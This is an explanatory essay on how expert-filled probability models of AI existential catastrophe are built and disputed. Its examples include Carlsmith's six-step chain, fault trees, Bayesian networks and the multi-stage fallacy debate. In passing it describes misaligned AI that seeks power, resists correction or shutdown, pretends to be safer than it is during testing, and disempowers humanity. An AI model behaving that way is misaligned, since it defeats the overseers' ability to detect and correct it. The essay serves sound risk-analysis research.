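# Structural and parametric disagreement in expert-filled models of AI catastrophe

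## Models of AI catastrophe whose numbers come from experts

Researchers have tried to estimate the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. Many of them use a *risk model*, which consists of a set of variables, the dependences among them, and a rule that combines their probabilities into the probability of the catastrophe. The variables are usually yes-or-no events, such as the release of a system that its makers cannot control. Experts supply the probabilities, but they often disagree about how likely an event is or which events belong in the model.

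Risk modelling is much older than AI, and engineers and insurers use it routinely. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide it into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They want the two done together, because estimates are incomplete without scenarios, and scenarios alone are little help to anyone weighing one risk against another.

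Estimates of most familiar risks can draw on recorded frequencies. A motor insurer counts last year's collisions, and an engineer can run a valve until it fails. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. Touzet and colleagues point to the lack of historical data on AI and to the fact that developers do not design the inner workings of a modern AI system part by part. Developers fit billions or trillions of numerical values to data, so they have no blueprint from which to work out how often the system will fail. Models of AI catastrophe therefore rely on informed judgement. Their probabilities are *subjective*, meaning that each one measures how strongly a particular person believes that something will happen, given what that person knows. A planned procedure for obtaining such probabilities, or other judgements, from experts is called *elicitation*.

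The model that has drawn most of the published objections began with one author writing down an argument and filling in his own numbers.

### Six conditions for a catastrophe by 2070

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written by Joe Carlsmith at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examines the main argument for fearing that AI systems will escape human control. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith loosely defines an *existential catastrophe* as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Extinction would qualify, and so might a permanent loss of control. He chose 2070 as the deadline for such a catastrophe because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the argument was right.

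The argument concerns one type of machine, which he calls an *APS system*, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system has three properties:

- It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
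- That model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, has the second property but not the third, because it models only the game.

Carlsmith worries about *misaligned* behaviour, which is unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives and not from a lack of skill. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk he gave in March 2022, he contrasts an employee who gives a bad presentation through incompetence with one who is competent but misaligned and cleverly steals the firm's money. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objectives may have reason to seek power and resist correction.

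Six conditions lead from there to catastrophe, and every number after the first is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has happened. By definition, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Multiplying in the same way for each further condition gives the probability that all six hold. This rule is exact even if the conditions are not independent, but for each number after the first, whoever supplies it must imagine a world in which all the earlier conditions have come true.

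| Condition, by 2070 | Probability, given the conditions above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
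| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent. He briefly defends each value. He bases the first on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's other investigations, and the second on how useful planning and awareness of the world would be for the work people want done. He leaves the remaining 20 per cent for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do that work instead.

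He found the third condition hard to judge and put its probability at 40 per cent. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would behave well in every possible situation, but the condition concerns only the situations a system actually encounters. Developers can restrict those situations, limit what the system can do, and train against any power-seeking they observe, and ordinary testing should expose many faults before release. But a system might pretend to be safer than it is, and firms in a race might release one they knew could be unsafe.

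For the fourth condition, he expects some actors to be much less careful than others and competition to push the rest to follow. Against this, he notes that smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings, and that a trillion-dollar mistake hurts whoever makes it. The fifth value is low because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of ending human control. The last is high, though he says he had not thought about it very much. It allows for the chance that the systems that took over would make a good future.

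Because the numbers are conditional, a reader can drop a step that seems settled. Treating the first condition as certain and keeping the other five values gives 7.9 per cent. Carlsmith notes that assuming sufficiently advanced systems exist would raise the figure.

He asked readers not to put much weight on any of this. When he entered low-end and high-end values for the conditions, the product ranged from about 0.1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had thought about recently. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. The note gives no new values for the six conditions, so readers can't tell which of them account for the rough doubling of his estimate.

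### The same argument as a chain, a fault tree and a network

The table above describes a *chain*. Each condition is a link, the catastrophe happens only if every link holds, and multiplying the links' probabilities gives the answer. A chain represents a single route to a single outcome.

Engineers who study accidents more often draw a *fault tree*. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, describe the form, which analysts have used for nuclear power plants and for the risk of nuclear war. The outcome, or top event, stands at the top. Below it branch the events and conditions that could produce it, joined by logic gates. An AND gate passes the fault upwards only if everything beneath it occurs, and an OR gate passes it if any one thing does. The six conditions sit under an AND gate. An OR gate above them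 makes room for something the chain leaves out:

```
Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070
└── OR
    ├── AND: all six conditions hold (about 5%)
    │   ├── 1. APS systems possible and affordable
    │   ├── 2. strong incentives to build them
    │   ├── 3. safe ones much harder to build than
    │   │      unsafe ones that look attractive
    │   ├── 4. deployed systems seek power, great damage
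    │   ├── 5. humanity permanently disempowered
    │   └── 6. disempowerment is an existential catastrophe
    └── routes that skip a condition (1 or 2 points more)
```

The lower branch also comes from Carlsmith. He calls his 5 per cent a lower bound, because an AI system could seize power without all six conditions being true. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. For such cases he would add "a percentage point or two", though he admits that the size of the addition is unprincipled. A fault tree can combine several routes to one outcome with an OR gate. Here the two branches cannot both be the cause, so their probabilities add. For two independent causes that can occur together, with probabilities a and b, the gate gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

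A *Bayesian network* has a node for each variable and arrows that run from a variable to those that depend on it directly, never in a loop. Each node carries a table of its probabilities, with one row for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In the chain, condition 3 has a probability only for worlds where condition 2 is true. In a network it needs two rows:

| APS systems are possible, and... | Probability of condition 3 |
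|---|---|
| there are strong incentives to build them | 40% |
| there are no strong incentives | about 15% |

Carlsmith did not publish the second row, but his appendix implies it. There he restates the argument with three conditions, leaving out incentives, and lowers the probability of condition 3 to 35 per cent because, he argues, fewer unsafe systems would look attractive enough to deploy without strong incentives. The 35 per cent has to be the average of the two rows, weighted 80 to 20, so the missing entry is (0.35 − 0.80 × 0.40) / 0.20 = 0.15. This result is rough because the inputs are round numbers.

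The extra row adds a second path through the model, in which APS systems are possible and condition 3 holds even though the incentives are weak. The probability of this combination is 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.15, or about 2 per cent. If the last three conditions had the same probabilities as before, the path would add about half a percentage point to the total. Those probabilities are probably too high for this path, since fewer people would be deploying the systems.

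A network can require many judgements. Six yes-or-no variables, each depending on all the earlier ones, need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 probabilities, although many would be zero by definition, since a system that cannot be built cannot be deployed. Carlsmith needed only six. But a network can express how the probability of one event changes with the state of several others, including when an earlier condition fails.

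### What the models are for

Carlsmith gave numbers mainly so that people could disagree with him usefully. Two people who both speak of "significant risk" may not know whether they disagree, but if each gives a number for the same six steps, they can see where they differ. Rohin Shah did this for the Alignment Newsletter and got 3 per cent, and later about 4. He could trace the small gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's to his greater optimism about remedies.

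The same arithmetic helps to compare interventions. Halving any one probability in a chain halves the product, so an intervention's effect depends on the proportion by which it changes a step's probability and not on where that step falls in the sequence. Better safety research that cut condition 3 from 40 to 20 per cent would bring the total down from 5.1 to 2.6 per cent, while a policy that cut condition 5 from 40 to 30 per cent would bring it down only to 3.9. Barrett and Baum join their fault tree to an *influence diagram*, a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions, to represent measures such as review boards for risky research or built-in limits on what an AI system can affect. They included no probabilities because they thought many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research, but they still expected the diagram to help show where the main uncertainties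 lie and which early events to watch for.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a regulatory scheme in which developers must build such models, independent experts audit them, and a regulator compares the resulting risk with a preset limit before certifying a system. Since 2025, researchers have also built expert-filled models of deliberate AI misuse, which similarly break a scenario into steps and give each a probability.

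All of these uses take the list of steps as given, but people with much the same fear list different steps. Barrett and Baum also have six conditions, but theirs concern an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it surpasses humans in every respect. Their list includes the failure of attempts to contain the AI and to deter it, but has no separate entry for incentives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts Carlsmith's argument under four headings, and Carlsmith himself could reduce it to three conditions.

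Experts who disagree with a number they gave can change it, but changing numbers doesn't resolve an objection to the model's structure. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, one of the report's reviewers, made a "serious complaint" about how the report breaks up the risk. He thought this breakdown might push everyone who used it, including the report's author and reviewers, towards estimates that were too low. This leaves open how the people who run such a model should respond when an expert objects to its structure.

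## How a disagreement about structure differs from a disagreement about numbers

Experts who doubt a model's list of steps often fill it in anyway, and their answers then look like everyone else's. This makes it hard to tell whether an expert objects to the model's numbers or to the model itself.

The *structure* of a risk model consists of its variables, the dependencies among them, the way their probabilities combine, and the definition of the outcome. A *parameter* is a number in that structure, such as the probability of one step given the steps before it. A disagreement between two experts is *parametric* if they can express it fully by entering different numbers into the same structure, and *structural* if they can't.

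An expert disagrees with a model's structure, and not only its numbers, if no set of numbers in that structure could reproduce what the expert believes, including what the expert expects to happen if somebody intervenes. Each number must keep the meaning on its label, so an expert who thinks a step has a 10 per cent chance can't enter 40 per cent to make the total come out right.

In symbols, let θ be a full set of numbers for the structure, V its variables (the outcome among them), P_θ the probabilities that follow from θ, and Q the expert's own probabilities. Write do(X = x) for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x from outside, as opposed to merely observing that X has that value. The structure can express the expert's beliefs if at least one θ satisfies both of these conditions, the second for every X that somebody might act on:

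- P_θ(V) = Q(V)
- P_θ(V | do(X = x)) = Q(V | do(X = x))

If every expert's beliefs pass, the experts disagree only about numbers. If one expert's beliefs fail, at least part of the dispute is structural.

### Two experts with the same total

Suppose experts A and B both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. A thinks a catastrophe requires powerful AI, then misalignment, then a failure to contain the results. B accepts A's probabilities for the first two steps but expects the danger to come from people and states fighting over the technology, whether or not the AI is misaligned.

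| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It is misaligned, given that it arrives | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe, given powerful misaligned AI | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Catastrophe, given powerful aligned AI | 0 | 0.125 |
| Total | 10% | 10% |

A's total is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25. B's is 0.8 × 0.125, because the later risk is the same with or without misalignment.

Suppose A writes the questionnaire. It has one question for each of the three steps in A's story, and A multiplies the answers. B answers honestly with 0.8, 0.5 and 0.125, which gives 5 per cent. Anyone who reads the results will conclude that B is half as worried as A and that they disagree only about the last step.

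B could get back to 10 per cent by entering 0.25 for the last step or 1 for misalignment, but B believes neither number. Entering either one anyway would still misstate B's view of interventions. A's form multiplies the probability of misalignment by the other factors, so if misalignment never happens, the total is zero whatever B enters elsewhere. B expects the total to stay at 10 per cent. No numbers entered in A's form can produce that result, so the disagreement is structural.

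| What changes | A expects | A's form, with B's answers | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Misalignment becomes half as likely | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Misalignment never happens | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Catastrophe becomes half as likely once powerful AI exists | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Powerful AI never arrives | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A and B would agree about the value of a ban on powerful AI and of better emergency planning, but they would disagree about the value of alignment research. A funder who averaged their questionnaires would get a risk of 7.5 per cent, all of which disappears if somebody solves misalignment. The average of their actual beliefs is a risk of 10 per cent, and solving misalignment removes only half of it. The questionnaire therefore makes the risk look smaller, and solving misalignment look more effective, than the experts believe.

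### The same distinction in other fields

Risk analysts usually write about *uncertainty*, meaning what one analyst does not know, whereas A and B disagree and may each be quite sure. Analysts still separate structure from parameters in much the same way. A glossary for medical guideline writers, in *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, defines structural uncertainty by how well a model's structure captures the key features of the system, and parameter uncertainty by inputs whose true values nobody knows. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, on models of whole energy systems, gives the cost of a solar panel as an example of a parameter and the mathematical form of a person's preferences as an example of structure.

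Health economists have worked on the problem longer than most, because they have to predict costs and benefits over patients' lifetimes from trials that last a few years. Jackson, Sharples and Thompson (2010), in *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, list the choices their field usually treats as structural, including which illnesses or events to represent, which of them can follow which, how the chance of each depends on the patient's characteristics or changes over time, and which data to use. Most of these choices have a counterpart in a model of AI catastrophe.

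The most exact account comes from Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*. They write the true answer as

Z = f(X) + δ

where f is the model, X its inputs and δ the *discrepancy*, the error that would remain even if every input had its true value. Applied to A's form, this gives a simple result. If B is right about the world, the true inputs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.125, the form returns 5 per cent, the truth is 10 per cent, and δ is 5 percentage points. If somebody then solves misalignment, the form returns zero, the truth is still 10 per cent, and δ has grown to 10 points. Adding a fixed correction to the total would repair the forecast but leave the advice wrong.

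Strong and his co-authors tried the idea on a British model of whether doctors should prescribe exercise. They worked backwards from the answer, asking of each formula whether true inputs would give a true output. Some formulas passed by definition, but others did not, such as the one that multiplied the risks of heart disease, stroke and diabetes as if they were independent. The team added 48 correction terms and, using their own judgement, typically gave each a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the quantity it corrected. The average benefit stayed at £247 per person, but the probability that the scheme was worth its cost fell from 0.77 to 0.66. On average, learning all the structural errors would have reduced the variance of the answer by twice as much as learning all the true inputs.

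They then rebuilt the part of the model that contributed most to this uncertainty, so that people who took up exercise gradually gave it up over the years. The average benefit fell to £71 and the probability to 0.59. The twofold ratio depends on their choice of 5 per cent. Their finding about which part mattered most is more robust, because it held in all 81 combinations when they halved or doubled that figure for different groups of terms.

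Engineers are less sure that the boundary is sharp. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, divides what analysts do not know about a reactor into parameter uncertainty, model uncertainty and completeness uncertainty, which concerns risks that the model leaves out. The NRC accepts in its guidance that it can be argued there is no precise distinction between the first two, since changing a parameter may amount to slightly changing the form of the model, but it still treats them differently. The example of A and B suggests how both positions can be right. Once a structure is fixed, B's beliefs either fit it or do not, but the answer may change if a different structure is chosen.

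### Structure gets less scrutiny

Modellers in several of these fields reportedly examine their numbers much more closely than their structures. *The state of macro-energy systems research* says that its own field's usual methods for handling uncertain parameters often do not address structure. *Exploring structural uncertainty in model-based economic evaluations* finds relatively little attention to structural uncertainty in the guidelines of national funding bodies, such as the committee that advises Australia on which drugs to subsidise.

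A modeller with a background in health economics applied the complaint to AI in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. The modeller searched the online forums where much of the writing on AI risk appears and found many methods for estimating parameters, including expert surveys, prediction markets and comparisons with biological brains, but only one published structure, Carlsmith's. The essay then added timing to that structure to show how much the answer could change. Structure gets less attention partly because anyone can challenge a number on the page, while noticing a missing event takes some expertise. The modeller also guessed that many AI researchers had come to the field from charity evaluation, where multiplying a few probabilities usually works well.

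The count of one is too low if a structure without numbers qualifies, since Barrett and Baum had published their fault tree in 2016. The count also covers only the forums, and more models have appeared since. But the imbalance is plausible, and Touzet and colleagues see something similar in more recent work. They write that most of this work treats building scenarios and estimating risk as separate tasks, and that published attempts at quantification tend to neglect how the probability of one event depends on another.

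The essay describes Carlsmith's chain as well suited to the question of whether the risk is large at all, but too simple for questions in which dates matter, so it does not conclude that the more detailed structure is always better. This fits the test above, which covers only the interventions and outcomes that somebody wants to use the model for.

### Adding the missing branch

A's form needs only one more question to accommodate B: how likely is a catastrophe if powerful AI arrives and is *not* misaligned? Call the answer f₀, and let f₁ be the probability of catastrophe with misalignment, p the probability of powerful AI and m the probability of misalignment. Then

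P(catastrophe) = p × [m × f₁ + (1 − m) × f₀]

A enters zero for f₀ and B enters 0.125. Both now get their 10 per cent, and each gets the effect they expect from solving misalignment, which leaves p × f₀. The same dispute has become parametric.

Health economists deliberately turn uncertainty about a model's structure into uncertainty about numbers. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* (Jackson, Bojke and colleagues, 2011) recommends expanding a model until its parameters cover every structural choice in question. If no data bear on a new parameter, the modeller can often ask experts for a probability distribution. Strong and colleagues say this transfers uncertainty from the structure to the inputs, where they think it is generally easier to manage.

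The distinction matters even though a large enough model can turn any structural dispute into a parametric one, because somebody first has to notice the missing branch, and the experts can only answer the form they receive. A's original form implicitly set f₀ to zero for every respondent, and nobody considered whether to defend that value because nobody saw it. Once the question is on the form, A may decide that zero was too confident. An answer of 0.01 would add 0.4 points to A's total.

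Some complaints about a missing branch are only about presentation. An expert may object that a model ignores aligned AI and then, when asked, put the probability of catastrophe on that branch at zero. The original model could already express this expert's beliefs. Carlsmith's six-step product is an intermediate case. He said that it leaves out routes to catastrophe that would add a percentage point or two, so it comes close to expressing his beliefs but does not fit them exactly.

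### Putting the steps in a different order

An expert might object that A has the steps in the wrong order. On probabilities alone, this can never be a structural disagreement. The *chain rule* of probability, which lies behind the multiplication in A's form, works in any order:

P(AI, misaligned, catastrophe)
= P(AI) × P(misaligned | AI) × P(catastrophe | AI, misaligned)
= P(catastrophe) × P(AI | catastrophe) × P(misaligned | AI, catastrophe)

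A and B can therefore start with the last event, catastrophe. Both give it a probability of 0.10, and both are certain that powerful AI was present if a catastrophe happened. A puts the probability that the AI was misaligned in that case at 1, and B puts it at 0.5. The products are still 0.10 and 0.05, but A and B now disagree on only one question, which was not in the original form. An expert may well find one order much easier to answer than another, but either order can represent any set of beliefs about the three events.

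By the chain rule, B's 5 per cent is exactly the probability B gives to powerful AI, misalignment and catastrophe all occurring. It is a mistake to call this B's probability of catastrophe, which includes another 5 per cent for catastrophes in which the AI was aligned. Defenders of a chain sometimes reply to critics that its probabilities are conditional and so already allow for dependence among the steps. That is true, but the chain still leaves out catastrophes that happen when one of the steps fails.

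Seven probabilities (1 + 2 + 4) are enough to describe any set of beliefs about which combinations of three yes-or-no events will occur. If a form includes all seven, nobody can raise a structural objection about probabilities without bringing in another event, though they can still object to the model's assumptions about cause and effect.

### Same probabilities, different causes

Two more experts, C and D, study how often developers cut safety testing short, and how often the systems they release are misaligned. They agree on what 100 typical releases would look like:

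| | Misaligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cut short | 30 | 20 |
| Full testing | 10 | 40 |

C thinks short testing causes misaligned releases because it lets bad systems through. D thinks commercial races make firms rush both training and testing, that rushed training produces the misalignment, and that the tests catch very little. C and D agree on every number in the table but disagree about what would happen if a regulator imposed full testing on everybody. C expects misaligned releases to fall from 40 in 100 to 20, the rate among systems that now get full testing, while D expects them to stay at 40.

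Suppose the form has an arrow from testing to misalignment, with entries for the chance of misalignment under short testing and under full testing. If D enters 0.6 and 0.2, the form matches the table but gets the effect of the regulation wrong. If D enters 0.4 and 0.4, it gets that effect right but contradicts the table. D's beliefs don't fit the form, even though C and D agree on every probability about the two events. The test has to mention interventions because a test based only on probabilities would count C and D as being in full agreement.

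Data can also be too limited to settle a model's structure when no one disputes a cause. Jackson and colleagues needed to predict lifetime survival for patients with implanted heart defibrillators, but had records for only 965 patients, followed for an average of 3.68 years. Several curves relating age to the risk of death fitted the records reasonably well but diverged at the oldest ages, where there were few patients. About a fifth of this population could expect to live past 80, so the choice of curve could affect the estimated value of the device. There are no records of an AI catastrophe, so agreement about the present is even weaker evidence of which structure is right.

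The same problem affects a familiar use of Carlsmith's chain. Halving the probability of his third condition, on the difficulty of building safe systems, halves the total only if the later probabilities stay the same. An expert might expect safety research to fix the easy cases and leave the ones that are hardest to detect. Suppose the research cuts the third condition from 40 to 20 per cent but raises the chance of great damage, given that condition, from 65 to 80 per cent. The total then falls from 5.1 to about 3.2 per cent, rather than to the 2.6 per cent expected from halving it. Carlsmith's six conditions can take the new numbers, but the model has no variable for the research and so can't represent its effect on both steps. This matters when comparing research programmes, but not when using the model only for its total.

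### A variable that one expert does not recognise

Expert E gives two probabilities, 0.8 that powerful AI arrives and 0.125 that it causes catastrophe if it does. Their product is again 10 per cent, but E has no number to enter for misalignment. This might be for either of two very different reasons.

E may work on something else, such as military strategy, and may never have divided the risk that way. E's numbers are compatible with A's, since half of 0.25 is 0.125, and equally compatible with B's, so E has to answer another question before anybody can place E on either side. Computer scientists have studied this situation for causal models, which are diagrams of what influences what. The method in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) merges experts' models when they are compatible, and a weaker version merges models that agree only on some of their parts. *Combining the Causal Judgments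 of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) extends the approach to experts whose models differ about a shared variable because the experts attend to different things.

The other possibility is that E rejects the variable. E might hold that a modern AI system has no settled objectives, only behaviour that varies with its users and instructions, so the question of whether it is misaligned has no true answer. Entering zero would record E as sure that every system is aligned, which E also denies. Entering 0.5 would record E as unsure of the answer, when E thinks there isn't one. If E leaves the box empty, the product can't be calculated. Adding a branch won't help, because every branch would depend on the variable that E rejects.

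One option is to look for an event that all the experts recognise. Strong and his co-authors advise breaking a model up so that its inputs and outputs are observable, because people judge observable quantities more easily. A, B and E could all estimate the chance that a deployed system resists a shutdown command and causes a billion dollars of damage before anyone stops it. But a system could be misaligned in A's sense for years without doing this, so the event leaves out part of what A means by misalignment.

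Sometimes no expert has thought of the variable. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, reserve *ignorance* for cases in which the relevant outcomes, mechanisms or dependences are unknown, so neither a probability nor a plausible range makes sense. The experts then have no disagreement to classify, though one may suspect that the list of variables is incomplete. The NRC deals with known omissions by extending the model or by showing that even a pessimistic estimate of the missing risk would be small. For unidentified omissions, it relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

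### Two readings of one definition

Two experts may also give different numbers because they read the same words differently. Suppose one takes "catastrophe" to mean a trillion dollars of damage and puts the last step at 0.25, while another takes it to mean the permanent end of human control and puts it at 0.05. Kutej and Rass use *ambiguity* for uncertainty that comes from vague terms, several possible interpretations or inconsistent definitions. Ambiguity can look like a dispute over a parameter, or over structure if the definitions are far enough apart. Experts can test for it by agreeing on the wording and answering again. If their answers then match, they had no dispute about the world, and neither has changed their mind. A and B would still disagree after any amount of clarification, because they expect different things to happen when somebody solves misalignment.

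### Three grades of disagreement

The cases above sort into three grades, according to what somebody would have to change before the expert's beliefs fit.

| Grade | Example | What the original form does to the expert's view | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different numbers | An expert who shares A's steps but puts the last at 0.1 | Records it correctly | Nothing beyond entering the number |
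| A missing branch or link | B, who expects catastrophe without misalignment; D, who blames races and not short testing | Gives a wrong total, or a right total with wrong effects from intervention | Add the branch or redraw the dependence, then ask everyone again |
| Different variables | E, who rejects the idea of misalignment | Has no place for it | Find events that both sides recognise, and accept that some meaning is lost |

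Published responses to Carlsmith's argument include disagreements about both numbers and structure. Rohin Shah used the same six steps with different numbers and reached an estimate of 3 per cent. Carlsmith also allows for routes that skip a condition, which would require an extra branch. Barrett and Baum's list belongs at least partly in the last row of the table, because someone who thinks in terms of containing a dangerous AI could give Carlsmith's six numbers but could not use them to show what better containment would achieve.

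The grades measure how much of the model has to change, which is a poor guide to how much the answer changes. Carlsmith's range from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent came entirely from different numbers in one structure, while the extra branch for weak incentives added only about half a percentage point. A common way to represent experts' disagreement is to fit a probability distribution to their answers, but this captures differences in numbers and misses differences in structure.

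Eli Lifland's worry that Carlsmith's breakdown leads people to estimates that are too low is harder to classify. Carlsmith's six steps can express a high estimate, since entering 90 per cent at every step gives 53 per cent, and Lifland did not claim otherwise. By the test above, this is not a structural disagreement, but experts may still fail to find suitable numbers.

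## Pessimists' objections: the chain of conditions and the routes left out

Nate Soares doubted that most people would give Carlsmith's six conditions the high numbers that a pessimistic total requires. At the time he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he agreed that the risk by 2070 is at least 5 per cent but thought the true figure far higher. Most of his comments dispute particular judgements, such as how well the world would respond to an early accident, and the rest dispute the method. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's total came largely from splitting the argument for catastrophe into steps. Carlsmith answered point by point.

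### Moderate doubt at every step

People who want to seem reasonably unsure tend to give each step a probability near one half. With n steps the product is then near 1/2ⁿ, which is 12.5 per cent for three steps and about 1.6 per cent for six. A person with no firm view of the overall probability can therefore reach almost any low figure by adding steps. This is the *multi-stage fallacy*. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the three-step and six-step figures, close to their geometric mean (the square root of their product, about 4.4 per cent), and worried that the fallacy had produced it.

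Carlsmith also answered a three-step version of his argument with 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent, close to his six-step total of about 5 per cent. The geometric mean of his answers was 61 per cent on the six-step version and 36 per cent on the three-step one. Someone who answered near the middle however many steps there were would have got a much higher total from the shorter version. The match is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't drive his estimate, because Carlsmith wrote that he had grown used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his versions consistent.

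The arithmetic does put a special burden on pessimists. Anyone who believes a total of T and has to spread it over n steps must give answers whose geometric mean is T^(1/n):

| Total the person believes | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| 50% | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| 77% | 92% | 96% | 98% |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent can reach that figure by giving each of the six steps a moderate probability. Reaching 77 per cent requires near-certainty about every step, which many people would hesitate to claim even if they were confident of the overall conclusion.

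Soares argued that the later answers should be that extreme. Each is conditional on the earlier steps having come true, and a world where they have is no longer typical. If powerful AI has arrived and making it safe has turned out to be hard, some underlying force, such as reckless competition, may have helped to bring this about, and the same force would make the remaining steps more likely. Soares also argued that the future usually surprises people, so if it follows the first two stages of a story that somebody wrote down in advance, the storyteller probably understood something, and the rest of the story deserves more trust.

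He proposed that good answers should give a total that nobody can lower by dividing a step into smaller ones. By the chain rule, a perfectly consistent person's answers meet this standard. If somebody splits a step with a 40 per cent probability in two, the new answers must still multiply to 40 per cent, or about 63 per cent each if they are equal. The dispute is over whether real people adjust their answers in this way.

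### Where the charge comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, described the fallacy in a post that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky's main example was an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thought that Silver had probably judged the later stages by what he believed about Trump at the start, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier ones. He separated three errors:

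- People multiply probabilities that are not properly conditional. Even those who know the rule find it hard to change their minds far enough when they only imagine the earlier steps coming true.
- People neglect other ways of reaching the outcome, so that some of the listed steps were never necessary.
- People give middling answers, and a motivated sceptic can exploit this by listing more steps.

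Of the three objections, only the neglect of other routes identifies a fault in a model's structure. Better estimates would fix the other two, although the structure may have led people to the bad estimates. Carlsmith had named much the same dangers in his report, and had also warned that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many separate things have to be true.

Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's own estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case. Kaufman replied that his numbers were conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. He had given a low probability to the worry that simulating a frozen person's brain would cost too much, because a civilisation that had got that far would very likely have cheap, powerful computers. He granted that nobody can fully imagine having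 seen the earlier steps happen, and he trusted such predictions less for that reason. But he thought the method was good in general, and his evidence was that businesses predict how many people will become customers much better by multiplying the rates at each stage than by guessing the final rate.

However, a business can usually count how many people pass each stage, while nobody can count AI catastrophes. Yudkowsky's side also had little data. Kaufman pointed out that the case against the method rested on two examples, one of them Kaufman's own, and asked for more.

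### Survival as the thing that needs several steps

In an appendix, Carlsmith restated his argument positively, as a list of ways in which things could turn out well. Each of his probabilities becomes one minus the original. Multiplying each by the probability of reaching that point gives its share of all futures:

| How the world avoids this catastrophe by 2070 | Probability, if the world gets this far | Share of all futures |
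|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build APS systems affordably | 35% | 35.0% |
| There are no strong incentives to build them | 20% | 13.0% |
| Safe ones are not much harder to build | 60% | 31.2% |
| Deployed systems never do great damage | 35% | 7.3% |
| Their power-seeking never disempowers humanity | 60% | 8.1% |
| The disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe | 5% | 0.3% |
| Total | | 94.9% |

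The restatement did not reassure Soares, because the arithmetic is unchanged. Somebody who gives every row 50 per cent gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which comes to 63/64 after six rows, so moderate doubt about each row still makes survival look almost certain. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the restatement to counter a different bias. People may give a low probability to any claim in front of them because they think scepticism is a virtue, and reversing the claims shows whether they are doing this.

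For a real counterweight, Soares wanted an argument in which *survival* needs several things to go right. He gave an example with three conditions:

- Humanity has at least 20 years to prepare.
- The technical problem of alignment turns out to be fairly easy.
- The research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it.

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might assign these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares stressed that the numbers were not his own. Carlsmith's list is a *catastrophe chain*, in which every condition must hold for catastrophe to occur, while Soares's is a *survival chain*, in which they must all hold for humanity to escape. Someone who gives every condition a 50 per cent probability gets a 12.5 per cent risk of catastrophe from a three-step catastrophe chain and an 87.5 per cent risk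 from a three-step survival chain.

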